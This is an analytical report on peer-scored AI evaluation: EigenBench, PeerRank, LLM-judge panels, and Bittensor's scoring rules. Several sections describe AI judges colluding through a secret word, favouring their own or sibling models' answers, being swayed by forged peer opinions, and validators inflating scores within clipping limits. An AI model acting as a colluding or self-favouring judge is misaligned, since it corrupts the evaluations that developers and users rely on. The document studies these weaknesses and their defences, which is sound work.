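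That is a good result for a method that never sees the correct answers, but random ranking is a weak baseline. Only a comparison with a plain average of the same judgments could show whether weighting the judges helped. GPQA also suits the assumption unusually well, because answering and judging draw on the same knowledge. A model that knows the answer to a physics question will usually recognise it when another model gives it, but a kind model won't necessarily be good at judging kindness in other models' responses.

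The comparison with people addresses kindness more directly. Chang and colleagues collected judgments from seven human volunteers and calculated how each divided their trust among the models. To compare two judges, they added up the differences in the share they gave each model. For example, judges who split their trust 50–30–20 and 40–40–20 among three models are 20 percentage points apart. On average, a human and a model were about as far apart as two humans, so a model judge can stand in for a person about as well as another person can, at least with these volunteers and scenarios. But if the volunteers disagreed a lot among themselves, a model could meet this standard without being close to any of them.

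Neither test included a judge that was trying to cheat. On GPQA, no model had instructions to favour a partner, and in the human comparison the models judged as themselves. A secret-word ring could pass both tests if its members behaved honestly during testing and used the word only afterwards. Like EigenTrust's spies, they would earn a good reputation before misusing it.

### Human judges as a trusted seed

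An appendix to the paper by Chang and colleagues describes an option to include human judges in the calculation as a trusted seed. People suit this role better than models in one respect, because they judge answers but do not submit any. They therefore gain nothing by raising their own scores, and support from a ring cannot increase their weight.

EigenTrust's restart rule shows how much this could help. Suppose the walker has a 20% chance at each step of jumping to a model chosen according to the humans' support. In the table above, two copies that preferred the secret word 99% of the time held 96% of the trust. If the humans like all the answers equally, the restarts lower this to 75%. If they dislike the odd word and give the two copies only 10% of their support, the copies hold 64%. Raising the restart probability to 50% lowers that to 35%.

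Human judges therefore need a large share of the weight to contain a determined ring, which undercuts the reason for using model judges. The choice of people also matters, because if two volunteers disagree about as much as a volunteer and a model do, replacing one small human panel with another could change the ranking. Someone also has to check that the panel has no ties to the developers whose models it judges.

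### Later versions and ValueArena

The paper first appeared in September 2025, and Chang and colleagues later presented it as a talk at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. An earlier version used only two human judges, one of whom was an author. Their judgments were further apart than those of people and models were on average, so that version suggested that models approximate human judgment at least as closely as people approximate each other. With seven volunteers, the two distances were about equal, a more modest but better-supported result. In the later work, the researchers also examined whether EigenBench can detect that a model has been trained on a "loving" constitution. The secret-word experiment remained in the appendix.

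In their conference slides, Chang and colleagues list three plans. The first is to have judges rate answers directly instead of comparing them in pairs. If every judge in a group of eight compares every pair of answers, each scenario takes 224 comparisons, or 448 if each pair is judged in both orders, whereas direct rating would take 64 ratings. The second is to use EigenBench to study the side effects of fine-tuning and the robustness of character training, which gives a model a chosen personality. The third is a public site called ValueArena, where visitors can see EigenBench leaderboards and compare answers themselves.

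Among other changes to the method, ValueArena (2026) gives a judge more trust when its verdicts agree with the fitted ranking in cases where another judge's do not. Trust no longer depends on how well a model behaves, which removes the assumption that kind models judge kindness best. But the new rule rewards agreement with the consensus, so a ring of colluding judges large enough to shift the consensus would gain trust by agreeing with it.

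ValueArena also adds restarts, which go to all judges equally, including the members of any ring. In the example with two copies, uniform restarts at 20% would leave the copies with 75% of the trust, the same share as if the seed were people who liked every answer equally.

The site fixes the average score of three reference models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) at 1500 so that scores are comparable between runs. As in the secret-word plot, that average cannot fall, so a ring's gains would be visible only in its own members' scores. The site estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the recorded judgments and refitting the model. This measures how much chance affected the scores, but if the ring votes consistently, most samples will contain much the same bias, and the error margins will be small even though the scores are biased.

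The description of ValueArena reports no test with coordinated judges, but it warns that judges bring their own preferences. The weighting can reduce the influence of a judge that often disagrees with the rest, but a preference shared by the whole pool still "shows up as 'truth'".

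## Panels of judge models: favouritism without agreement

EigenBench gives some judges more weight than others. PeerRank, published in February 2026, counts all judges equally and relies on hiding names and discarding the scores models give themselves. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) ran it on twelve commercial models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models wrote the questions, answered them and graded the answers.

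### How PeerRank works

Each of the twelve models wrote 35 questions, 420 in total, on factual knowledge, reasoning, current events, creative tasks and practical advice. Nobody edited or removed any. Every model then answered every question, with search results supplied only for current events. Each model then scored all twelve answers to each question from 1 to 10, without web access. A full round of grading produces 60,480 scores.

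A model's peer score is the average of the scores the other eleven models gave it. To measure bias, the researchers ran the grading three times. In the first round, judges saw which model had written each answer, and the answers came in random order. In the second, the names were hidden but the order was fixed. In the third, the names were hidden and the order was random, and only this round counts towards the final ranking. The name effect is a model's peer score in the first round minus its score in the third, and the position effect is its score in the second minus its score in the third.

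Answers in the first slot gained 0.39 points on average, while those in the ninth lost 0.12. Better-known models scored higher when judges could see their names. These effects are small on a ten-point scale, but the top two models were almost tied, so a fixed order could have determined which one ranked first.

To measure self-preference, Margalit and colleagues subtract the score a model's peers give it from the score it gives itself. Most models rated themselves higher than their peers did, and a few rated themselves the same or lower. This measure mixes favouritism with leniency. A judge that gives every answer one point more than other judges do will show a self-preference of 1, even though it treats its own answers like any others. A harsh judge can favour itself and still show little or no self-preference. Models with higher peer scores tended to grade more harshly (a correlation of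 −0.76), so the figures probably understate self-preference among the best models.

The researchers also compared peer scores with accuracy on two sets of questions with known answers. Across the twelve models, the correlation was 0.90 on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 0.87 on GSM8K, which contains school maths problems. The scores that models gave themselves had a correlation of only 0.54 with accuracy on TruthfulQA, which is a good reason to discard them. But neither peer-score correlation could reveal a misconception that all twelve models share, because every model would lose the same mark for accuracy and receive the same undeserved praise, leaving the ranking unchanged.

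### Relatives on the panel

Discarding self-scores does not remove family preference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had two models in PeerRank, so six of the twelve models had a sibling among their eleven judges. A sibling that adds a full point raises a model's peer score by only 0.09. If one developer had six of the twelve models and each added a full point to its siblings' scores, their peer scores would each rise by 0.45, more than the advantage of the first slot.

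Family preference is hard to measure because models from the judge's own family may score higher simply by giving better answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusts for answer quality before estimating bias. It found that GPT and Claude judges still gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The effects were small, but the self-preference was about as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses judges that never score their own outputs, so it can study family preference but not self-preference.

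### Rewording answers to hide their author

Hiding names achieves little if a judge recognises its own writing. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested whether light rewording could prevent this. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, with a short reason for each answer. They then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. The study focused on pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong. There, a judge that identified the wrong answer as its own was also more likely to prefer it (a correlation of 0.63).

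Another model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Thirty human annotators compared 500 original and reworded answers and found no difference in quality, yet the judges became better at rejecting their own mistakes. In a follow-up with four more judges, accuracy on these pairs rose from 27% to 34% for Mistral Small, 29% to 32% for Kimi K2, 28% to 31% for GPT-OSS 20B and 61% to 64% for GLM-4.5-Air, which was the only one of the four above the 50% expected from random guessing.

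It is also uncertain whether rewording works by preventing recognition. Mistral Small gained the most, but it had identified its own answers only 8% of the time before the rewording. A judge that no longer favours its own text may also stop favouring its own answers when they are correct. When those cases are included, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three. It fell most for DeepSeek-V3, although that model was especially inclined to favour its own wrong answers.

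Mahbub and Feng then tried a more thorough version, in which the judge paraphrased its competitor's answer so that both were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. With no difference in style left, the judges chose the answer they agreed with, which the paper calls "shared belief". A judge that misreads a story when answering will usually misread it again when grading, and rewording the answers can't correct that.

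In a panel like PeerRank's, every answer comes from one of the judges, so the operator would have to prepare a different set of answers for each judge or have an outside model reword them all. Mahbub and Feng did not test rewording both answers in a pair. Replacing two words with synonyms could also easily leave in place an agreed secret word like the one in the EigenBench experiment.

### Similar models make similar judgments

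If shared belief drives self-preference, a judge should also favour unrelated models that happen to make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with nine judges and 39 models on 8,707 exam-style questions. They measured similarity by how often two models choose the same option, compared with what chance would produce:

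similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement depends on accuracy, because two good models will often agree just because both are right. If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both pick the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities that models assign to each option instead of only their final choices.

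The judges then decided, without an answer key, whether free-text answers to the same questions were correct. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, however, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

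Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves, but their results could arise without any such preference. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answer, so it will accept a wrong answer that matches its own, whoever wrote it. The effect on the ranking is the same either way. The problem may be growing, since they also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

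### How shared errors act like collusion

Suppose three judges each identify the better of two answers 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, because all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. If their errors always coincide, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

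Two judges are enough to cause this. If A and B make exactly the same mistakes, they always vote together and outvote C, so the panel is right 80% of the time however good C is. The effect is the same as if A and B had colluded to vote as a bloc. A competitor whose mistakes lead A to vote for it also gets B's vote, and therefore a majority.

Real judges fall somewhere between the two extremes. If r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of n judges is worth about

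n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured a correlation of 0.39, which gives its figure of 2.2 for nine judges. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so even a hundred such judges would be worth less than 2.6.

The judges in that study decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, whereas a panel of independent judges of the same quality should have reached about 94%. On a second dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2% and the panel of nine 77.7%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy barely helped, which counts against trying to repair a panel by adjusting the weights. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the overlap in their errors. In about half of the unanimous errors, the judges saw a contradiction where most of 100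 human annotators did not.

Some of these errors are debatable, because the researchers deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. But even on the items where at least 80% of annotators gave the same label, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

Choosing judges from different developers helps less than one might expect. In this panel, the errors of same-family pairs had a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found a wider gap among 21 judge configurations, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Those 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, yet the panel outperformed every member. A vote can therefore still be useful when errors overlap,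 although it tends to do worse than a member that is much better than the rest, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this panel.

Ignoring the overlap also makes weak results look conclusive. In an example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges compared 100 pairs of answers. Counting their 1,000 votes as independent gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52, which is below the threshold.

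### When judges see other opinions

Two studies from August 2026 suggest that letting judges on a panel read each other's opinions can do more harm than good, although it could in principle help them correct each other's mistakes.

Shu (2026), in *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, used seven judges from seven companies. Each judge looked at an image, a question and two responses, and chose the better response. Before seeing the responses, it answered a factual question about the image, on the point where the two responses disagreed. Shu could then show a judge another panel member's answer to that question, or a false answer that a model outside the panel had written to look like a panel member's.

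On the larger of two datasets, the forged statements overturned 35.4% of verdicts that were originally correct, while genuine mistakes by panel members overturned 23.6%. The forgeries were written to be brief and confident, so the difference may come from style. The supposed source hardly mattered, since the rate of overturned verdicts changed by less than 0.2 percentage points when Shu quoted a judge's own earlier answer back to it and labelled it as a peer's. The attacker needs access to the software that passes opinions between judges, which a developer who only submits answers would not normally have.

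Shu's defence compares a quoted opinion with what most of the other judges answered independently. If the two conflict, the panel ignores the quote and the judge's original verdict stands. This blocked 84.9% of the forgeries and wrongly rejected 4.9% of the genuine, correct opinions. The net loss of accuracy from forgeries fell from 20.3 percentage points to 0.5. As Shu acknowledges, the check needs a trustworthy majority. If most judges make the same mistake, a forgery that agrees with them will pass.

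A simpler defence is not to show judges any opinions. In Shu's experiment, genuine peer opinions raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, and the margin of error included zero. An operator who withholds opinions therefore loses little accuracy and prevents the attack completely.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) examined how honest judges rate answers when they can see what others think. A model answered a question, read statements attributed to six named people, and answered again. The researchers had written the statements to be all correct, all wrong, or evenly split. Judges then rated the revised answer twice on a scale of 1 to 5, once on its own and once with the six statements beside it. The answer was identical both times, so any consistent change in the rating had to come from the judge.

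The statements affected the answers. On TruthfulQA, a classifier's estimate of how far the answers supported the wrong claim rose from 14% to 33% after six wrong statements, and fell to 9% after six correct ones. The statements also affected the judges, but in opposite directions. Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when the six people were right and lower ratings when they were wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5 7B's ratings hardly changed. A panel's average could therefore stay the same while most of its members' ratings changed, and replacing one judge could move the average in either direction.

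PeerRank is exposed to this effect because its judges see all twelve answers to a question, so they can tell what most of the models believe even when the names are hidden. They see every answer in all three grading rounds, so comparing the rounds cannot show how much this matters.

Guerra and colleagues also included answers that they knew to be right or wrong. The four open-weight judges gave a 4 or 5 to only 73.3% of the right answers without an answer key, compared with 97.5% when they had one. Any operator with a few dozen questions whose answers are known could run the same check to find some of the shared errors that agreement between judges hides.

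### When the judge is part of the system

So far the competitors have not adapted to their judges. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, by Dietz at the University of New Hampshire, considers what happens when they do. Its argument concerns search and question-answering systems, whose developers increasingly use judge models to reorder results or select training data. At first, a judge agrees with human assessors, and everyone accepts it as reliable. Developers then build the same judge, or a similar one, into their systems. The leaderboard comes to measure how closely a system agrees with the judge, and nobody notices because the scores still look good.

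Dietz argues that varied panels cannot prevent this, because developers can build anything the evaluation uses into their own systems. Developers can train against a whole panel, and judges from different model families have learned from much the same text.

Existing experiments suggest that variety helps, at least when nobody has adapted to the panel. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) exposed judges to misleading cues, such as false appeals to authority, and had a second model audit their verdicts. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, an auditor from the same family raised accuracy under false appeals to authority from 66.5% to 74.0%. GPT-4o was the better auditor for three of the four kinds of cue. But neither this study nor *SynthAVE* let competitors train against the judges, so neither addresses Dietz's main point.

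Suppose a developer submits only answers that judge A approves. Three judges then grade them by majority, and each judge, including A, approves 20% of all wrong answers. The table shows the calculated percentage of submitted wrong answers that get past the panel. The last column assumes that all judges give the same verdict on 39% of wrong answers and decide independently on the rest, which reproduces the correlation in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

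| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 10 | 14 |
| Filtering by A, which is not on the panel | 10 | 45 |
| Filtering by A, which is on the panel | 36 | 61 |

Replacing A with an outsider solves the problem completely if errors are independent. If they overlap, it only lowers the figure from 61% to 45%, still more than three times the figure before filtering. So Dietz overstates the case in treating variety as no safeguard, but is right that it cannot restore the panel to its original state. A developer that can consult all three judges in advance can ensure that they approve every wrong answer it submits.

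The filter also removes the 80% of wrong answers that A catches, so the system does improve. Dietz accepts this and reports that such gains persist when people do the grading. But the panel has become much worse at finding the remaining mistakes, at the point when developers most want to know about them.

Dietz proposes collecting new human judgments on the current systems in every round of evaluation, arguing that human judgment is the one thing developers cannot build in. That is only partly true, because developers already train models to predict human preferences, and a system can also learn to exploit people's weaknesses. But developers cannot filter directly against a judgment that nobody has made yet, so it matters that the judgments are new as well as human. People's errors also overlap less than models' errors do. On the sentence tasks in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ten human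 annotators were equivalent to an estimated four to six independent ones, while the nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5.

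## Bittensor: paying for AI outputs by peer scores

Unlike the judge models on a panel, participants in Bittensor, a blockchain network, can profit from the scores they give. The network pays them in its own token, TAO, according to the scores they give each other's AI outputs. Rao, Steeves and colleagues (2021) set out the original design in *BitTensor*. They argued that benchmarks push models towards narrow tasks and that a few large companies control access to the best AI. They proposed a market in which models would set the price of each other's work.

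### Votes weighted by tokens

In the 2021 design, each participant, or peer, trains a model on its own data and can use other peers' outputs as inputs. During training the model learns how much each of those outputs helps it, and the peer publishes these weights as its row of an endorsement matrix, W. The tokens a peer holds are its stake, S, and determine how much its row counts. Peer j's rank is the sum over all peers i of w_ij × s_i. For the whole network, the ranks are

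R = WᵀS.

Each round, the blockchain creates new tokens and divides them among the peers in proportion to their ranks. The new tokens then count as stake, so a peer that others rate highly gains influence as well as money. People can also buy influence by buying tokens.

Apart from such purchases, the calculation closely resembles EigenTrust. If every row adds up to 1 and never changes, each peer's share of the stake approaches the score that EigenTrust without restarts would give it. The design therefore has the same weakness, and the ring of D and E in the earlier five-party example would eventually own almost all the stake.

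Nobody can check whether a peer's published weights are honest without access to that peer's model. Rao and colleagues expected most participants to choose weights that raise their own rank. A collusion ring, which they call a "cabal", that holds 20% of the stake can vote itself 20% of every batch of new tokens without producing anything useful, even if no outsider endorses it.

Bittensor tries to discourage collusion partly by making honest endorsements useful to the peers who give them. Peers prioritize incoming requests by stake-weighted endorsement, so a peer that wants quick access to a good model has a reason to rate that model highly. In a simulation of this market, the ranking came closer to the ideal one the more peers valued improving their own models. But a cabal has no use for other peers' outputs, so the prospect of slower access does not deter it from rating dishonestly.

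### The trust term

To deal with cabals, Rao and colleagues multiplied each peer's rank by a second number, trust, which is high only for peers endorsed by a majority of stake. Their simulation used

T = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5))),

where x is the share of all stake behind the peer. In the full design, stake counts as being behind a peer if its holder endorses that peer directly or through a strong enough chain of other peers. With 30% of the stake behind it, a peer has a trust of 0.12. At 50% trust is 0.5, and at 70% it is 0.88. New tokens go to peers in proportion to rank times trust.

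The simulation had two groups, an honest one with 51% of the stake and a cabal with 49%, and neither endorsed the other. Each round increased the token supply by 10%. The cabal's share fell slowly at first, to 48.8% after one round and 42.6% after ten. The decline then sped up because a smaller share meant less trust. After 100 rounds, the cabal held 0.012% of the stake.

The cabal's share of the supply shrinks because the others receive more new tokens, though the cabal never loses any. After 100 rounds, the supply has grown almost 14,000-fold, while the cabal's holding has more than tripled. If the supply grew by only 1% per round, the same decline would take nearly ten times as many rounds.

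Only the variable names in the simulation mark one group as honest. If the cabal starts with 51% of the stake, the same code reduces the honest group to 0.012% in 100 rounds. The trust term therefore protects whichever group holds the majority. Two groups that endorse only themselves would keep their shares indefinitely without the term, but with it, a cabal that buys just over half of the stake will end up with nearly all of it. In *PoGO*, a proposal for a different way of rewarding AI training on a blockchain, Orlicki (2025) judges that the majority rule only partly mitigates collusion.

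The result also depends on honest peers endorsing each other. Suppose they hold 60% of the stake, split equally between peers who work on text and peers who work on images, and neither group endorses the other because it has no use for the other's outputs. Each group is then endorsed by 30% of the stake and has a trust of 0.12, while a united cabal with the remaining 40% has a trust of 0.27 and receives 60% of the new tokens. Such a split is quite plausible, since Rao and colleagues planned to start with text and add images and speech later, with incentives to connect the parts.

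Bittensor's designers recognised the danger and proposed that stake which stays disconnected should lose voting power until most of the rewards go to peers with majority support. They say this process converges on the largest connected group, which in the example is the cabal.

The simulated cabal, like the ring in the EigenTrust simulation, received no endorsements from honest peers. The result therefore does not cover a cabal in which some members earn trust by doing useful work and pass it on to the rest.

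### Clipping weights to a majority

Bittensor has since divided its network into subnets, each a market for one kind of work, such as answering text prompts, translating or storing files. Miners do the work and validators score it. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025), 41% of a subnet's new tokens go to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's creator. Token holders who don't want to run a validator can delegate their stake to one, which votes with it and takes a commission.

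The current scoring rule caps the weight a miner can receive from any validator. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* defines the cap for a miner as the highest weight w such that validators holding at least half of the stake gave the miner w or more. Any higher weight is clipped to w. A miner's total is the sum of the clipped weights, each multiplied by the validator's stake, and miners share their part of the new tokens in proportion to these totals. The required share of stake, called kappa, is 0.5 by default, and only the network's root governance can change it.

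Suppose validators A, B and C hold 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 of the stake and give miner X weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Only C, with 0.25 of the stake, supports a weight of 0.9. B and C together hold 0.60 and both support at least 0.3, so the ceiling is 0.3. Without clipping, X's total would be

0.40 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.41.

With C's weight clipped to 0.3, the total falls to 0.08 + 0.105 + 0.075 = 0.26.

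Clipping also reduces C's pay. Each validator builds up "bonds" with the miners it supports, which entitle it to a share of validator pay that grows with those miners' earnings. The bonds change gradually, and each update typically gives 10% weight to the validator's new weights and 90% to its previous bonds. Under the default penalty, only the part of a weight that remains after clipping counts toward bonds. Once the bonds have settled, a validator's pay is proportional to its stake times the sum of its weights after clipping.

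To see whether cheating is profitable, suppose C secretly owns X, and the only other miner, Y, receives the rest of each validator's weight. C honestly thinks X deserves 0.25. The table shows what C and X earn, in percent, if C reports 0.25 or a higher weight.

| Weight C gives X | X's share of miner pay | C's share of validator pay | Their share of both pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (honest) | 24 | 26 | 25 |
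| 0.30 | 27 | 26 | 27 |
| 0.90 | 32 | 12 | 22 |

The blatant lie costs C more than X gains. Without clipping, the lie would have raised their combined share to 33%. X still earns a third more than if C had scored honestly, partly because clipping only lowers scores. C gave Y just 0.1, and nothing raises that score to what the majority thinks Y deserves.

C gains by exaggerating slightly. If it gives X 0.3, the ceiling rises to 0.3 and C loses nothing to clipping. A cabal therefore does best to exaggerate only as far as the honest validators' disagreements allow, and it can exaggerate more when they disagree more.

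Bittensor found the same relationship in simulations of a network with 512 participants, 64 of them validators. Honest miners had to do 60% of the useful work to stop an honest majority with 60% of the stake from shrinking when the weights on each side did not vary. This share rose to 67% when the weights had a standard deviation of 0.2 times their average, and to 73% at 0.4 times. Bittensor reports that real validators typically fall between 0.2 and 0.4. At 0.4, a cabal with 40% of the stake that does 30% of the useful work can gradually gain a majority, which Bittensor compares to the 51% attack on Bitcoin.

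Raising the threshold does not help. If a weight needed the support of 60% of the stake, an honest majority with 55% could no longer protect its own miners, because a cabal with the other 45% could lower their ceilings by giving them low marks. A 40% threshold would let smaller cabals set high ceilings for themselves. At 50%, the rule favours any group with more than half of the stake, as the 2021 design did. Magableh (2026), in *Agentic, Context-Aware Risk Intelligence in the Internet of Value*, lists misranking by such a coalition as a risk that remains under the rule.

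The simulations assume that honest validators' weights are correct on average, so they leave out shared bias. If validators with most of the stake use the same judge model, its mistakes affect the ceilings, and a validator that corrects for them loses pay. A validator also loses pay if it discovers a good new miner before the others do. The miner's ceiling is zero until validators with half of the stake give it some weight, so under the full penalty the discoverer earns no bond with it until then. Bittensor acknowledges that the full penalty may discourage exploration too much and lets subnets reduce it. In its simulations, removing the penalty raised the share of useful work that honest miners had to do from 73% to 78%.

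### Copying the consensus

A validator that agrees with the consensus loses nothing to clipping, so it doesn't need to evaluate any miners if it can find out the consensus. Bittensor publishes every validator's weights so that anyone can check that payments are fair, but this also lets validators copy each other's weights.

Copiers can earn more than honest validators. In the table's first row, all three validators are honest. A gives X and Y weights of 0.2 and 0.8, B gives 0.3 and 0.7, and C gives 0.25 and 0.75. The ceilings are 0.25 and 0.75, so A and B each lose 5% of their weight to clipping. A small copier that submits 0.25 and 0.75 loses nothing and earns about 5% more per token than A or B. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large copiers have used this strategy and earned more per token than honest validators.

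Copying also appeals to new validators, who need stake to earn much but need good returns to persuade people to delegate stake to them. *Weight Copying*, a page by Taostats, a company that tracks the network, describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem that copying solves.

Unlike a cabal that gives false endorsements, validators who copy others' ratings need not favour any miner, but they make the consensus look better supported than it is. If validators with 70% of the stake copy the rest, the ratings depend on the work of validators with only 30%. Those validators' errors then look like widely held opinions, and a cabal that makes up most of that 30% could steer the whole subnet.

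Bittensor's remedy is called commit-reveal. Each validator first submits its weights in a form that nobody can read, and the network publishes them later, when they may be out of date. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper by Opentensor, which developed the protocol, tests a version in which validators publish a hash, a short code computed from the weights and a random number. If a validator later changes its weights, they no longer match the hash. Without the random number, identical weights would always produce the same hash, and a copier could recognise one it had seen before. The current version encrypts the weights and unlocks them automatically after a set time.

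The working paper simulated a copier with 5% of the stake in each of 30 subnets, using about two days of real weights. The copier always submitted the latest consensus it could see, and the simulation varied how long the weights stayed hidden. In 20 subnets, a long enough delay pushed the copier's return per token below the median validator's. A 72-minute delay was enough in five of those 20. In the other 10 subnets, the copier still earned more per token than the median validator when weights were hidden for about a day.

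A copier might continue even if it earns less than the median, though. If it delegated its tokens to an honest validator instead, it would pay an 18% commission by default. Copying is therefore the better choice unless it earns less than 82% of the median return, which did not happen in any of the 30 subnets. In five subnets where the delay worked, the copier earned about 95% of the median. An honest validator that spends more than 5% of its income on evaluation would be worse off than that copier.

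Hiding the weights works only if the miners' relative quality changes while they are hidden. The paper's mathematical argument uses a case where the consensus switches at random between two sets of weights, so a copier is out of date half the time. If the same miners stay on top for weeks, old weights are nearly as good as new ones. Bittensor advises subnet owners to set tasks that force miners to keep improving, and concedes that nothing can prevent copying where rankings barely change. Longer delays also make it harder for good new miners to gain recognition before the network removes them for low scores.

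Commit-reveal doesn't stop a cabal either, because its members can agree on their weights in private before they submit them. The Opentensor paper suggests slipping in occasional tests with known answers and fining validators that fail them, but leaves this to future work. If one task in a hundred were a test, the fine would have to be roughly a hundred times the gain from cheating on one task. The paper also suggests peer prediction, which pays validators by rules designed to reward honest reports where no answer is known.

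### Who controls the stake

Both versions of the scoring rule assume that honest participants hold most of the stake, so it matters how many people would have to collude to get a majority. Lui and Sun studied daily records of 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority. Small and recently created subnets tended to be the most concentrated.

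Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised-AI company, so they have an interest in how Bittensor compares with its rivals. Their data come from the blockchain, so others can check the figures. Most wallets in the data belong to miners, who do not vote on scores and have less reason to hold stake, so a low percentage of wallets is partly due to how the network works. One person can own several wallets, so control may be even more concentrated than it looks. But much of a validator's stake may belong to delegators, who can leave if it misbehaves. Lui and Sun show that a few wallets could have taken over many subnets, but they do not document a case in which this happened.

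Lui and Sun's other main finding is that rewards follow stake more closely than performance. Among miners, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.5 to 0.8 in most subnets, while that between performance and reward was only 0.1 to 0.3.

The data do not fully support that conclusion. They measure a miner's performance by its on-chain trust score, which Bittensor defines as the fraction of the miner's total that remains after clipping. In the three-validator example, X's trust is 0.26 / 0.41, or 0.63. A miner that every validator rates equally badly loses nothing to clipping, so its trust is 1. Trust therefore measures how much validators agree about a miner, and it probably would not predict reward very well even if validators judged quality perfectly.

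The correlation with stake is also ambiguous for miners. Under the published formulas, a miner's pay depends on the stake of the validators that endorse it, not on its own stake. Miners that earn a lot and keep their tokens staked will accumulate large stakes, which would produce the same correlation. A miner could also buy influence by acquiring a validator, the reverse of what C did with X, but the correlation cannot show how often this happens. For validators, whose pay does depend on their own stake, the formulas predict the correlation of 0.80 to 0.95.

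Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile. In their data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But they applied the cap to existing holdings, and a large holder could get around it by spreading tokens over many wallets. The cap would then bring back the incentive to create Sybil identities, which weighting by stake removes.

### After the 2025 change

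On 13 February 2025, the day after Lui and Sun's data end, Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens among subnets. Until then, the 64 largest validators had decided each subnet's share. Under the new system, Dynamic TAO, each share is based on a valuation that depends on the stake in the subnet. Lui and Sun expected the change to affect concentration considerably and called for a new study, so their percentages may not hold for the current system.

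The evidence since then is thinner and comes mostly from people with an interest in the network. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying in a Move to Strengthen Validating* reported a claim made in August 2025 by TrustedStake, a company that stakes customers' tokens, that the difference in yield between copiers and other validators had become "negligible". The company credited newer versions of commit-reveal and of the scoring rule, along with its own method of choosing validators. Even if the claim is right, equal yields would favour copiers because they avoid the cost of evaluation. In August 2026, Bittensor was still urging subnet owners in its documentation to make copying unprofitable.

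By February 2026 the network had 128 subnets, twice as many as in Lui and Sun's data. If new subnets are still the most concentrated, this growth will have added easy targets for manipulation. In MPost's interview *Decentralized AI In Action* that month, Mark Basa, who runs a site that tracks the subnets, said some had received millions and "built very little". Basa is otherwise enthusiastic about Bittensor, which makes his criticism more credible, but he did not name the subnets or say whether collusion was to blame. A subnet can also waste money without collusion, if its validators honestly score a task that nobody needs.

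Some tasks can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. Magableh designed a subnet in which miners forecast events such as sharp price falls, and validators score the forecasts 24 hours later against what happened. Validators could still submit false weights, but anyone with the forecasts and the market data could show that the weights were false. The subnet had run only on Bittensor's test network, and Magableh had not yet measured how well the scoring worked with competing miners.

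The most public dispute was about control of the network rather than the scoring rule. Covenant AI, which had used Bittensor to train a 72-billion-parameter model on computers across the internet, left the network, and its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's decentralisation "theatre". According to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, a German news report, Dare accused the co-founder Jacob Steeves of having far more control than the network's public image suggests. The company alleged that payments to its subnets had been suspended and that Steeves's side had pressured it by visibly selling tokens. TAO fell by about 18%. BTC-ECHO noted that nobody had independently confirmed the allegations.

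If they are true, a miner could earn the support of a majority of stake and still go unpaid because one person objected. People close to Steeves responded by announcing a new model that would tie ownership of a subnet to locked tokens. That might make it harder to take a subnet from its owner, but it would not change the validators' incentives.

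## Chatbot Arena: rigged votes on a public leaderboard
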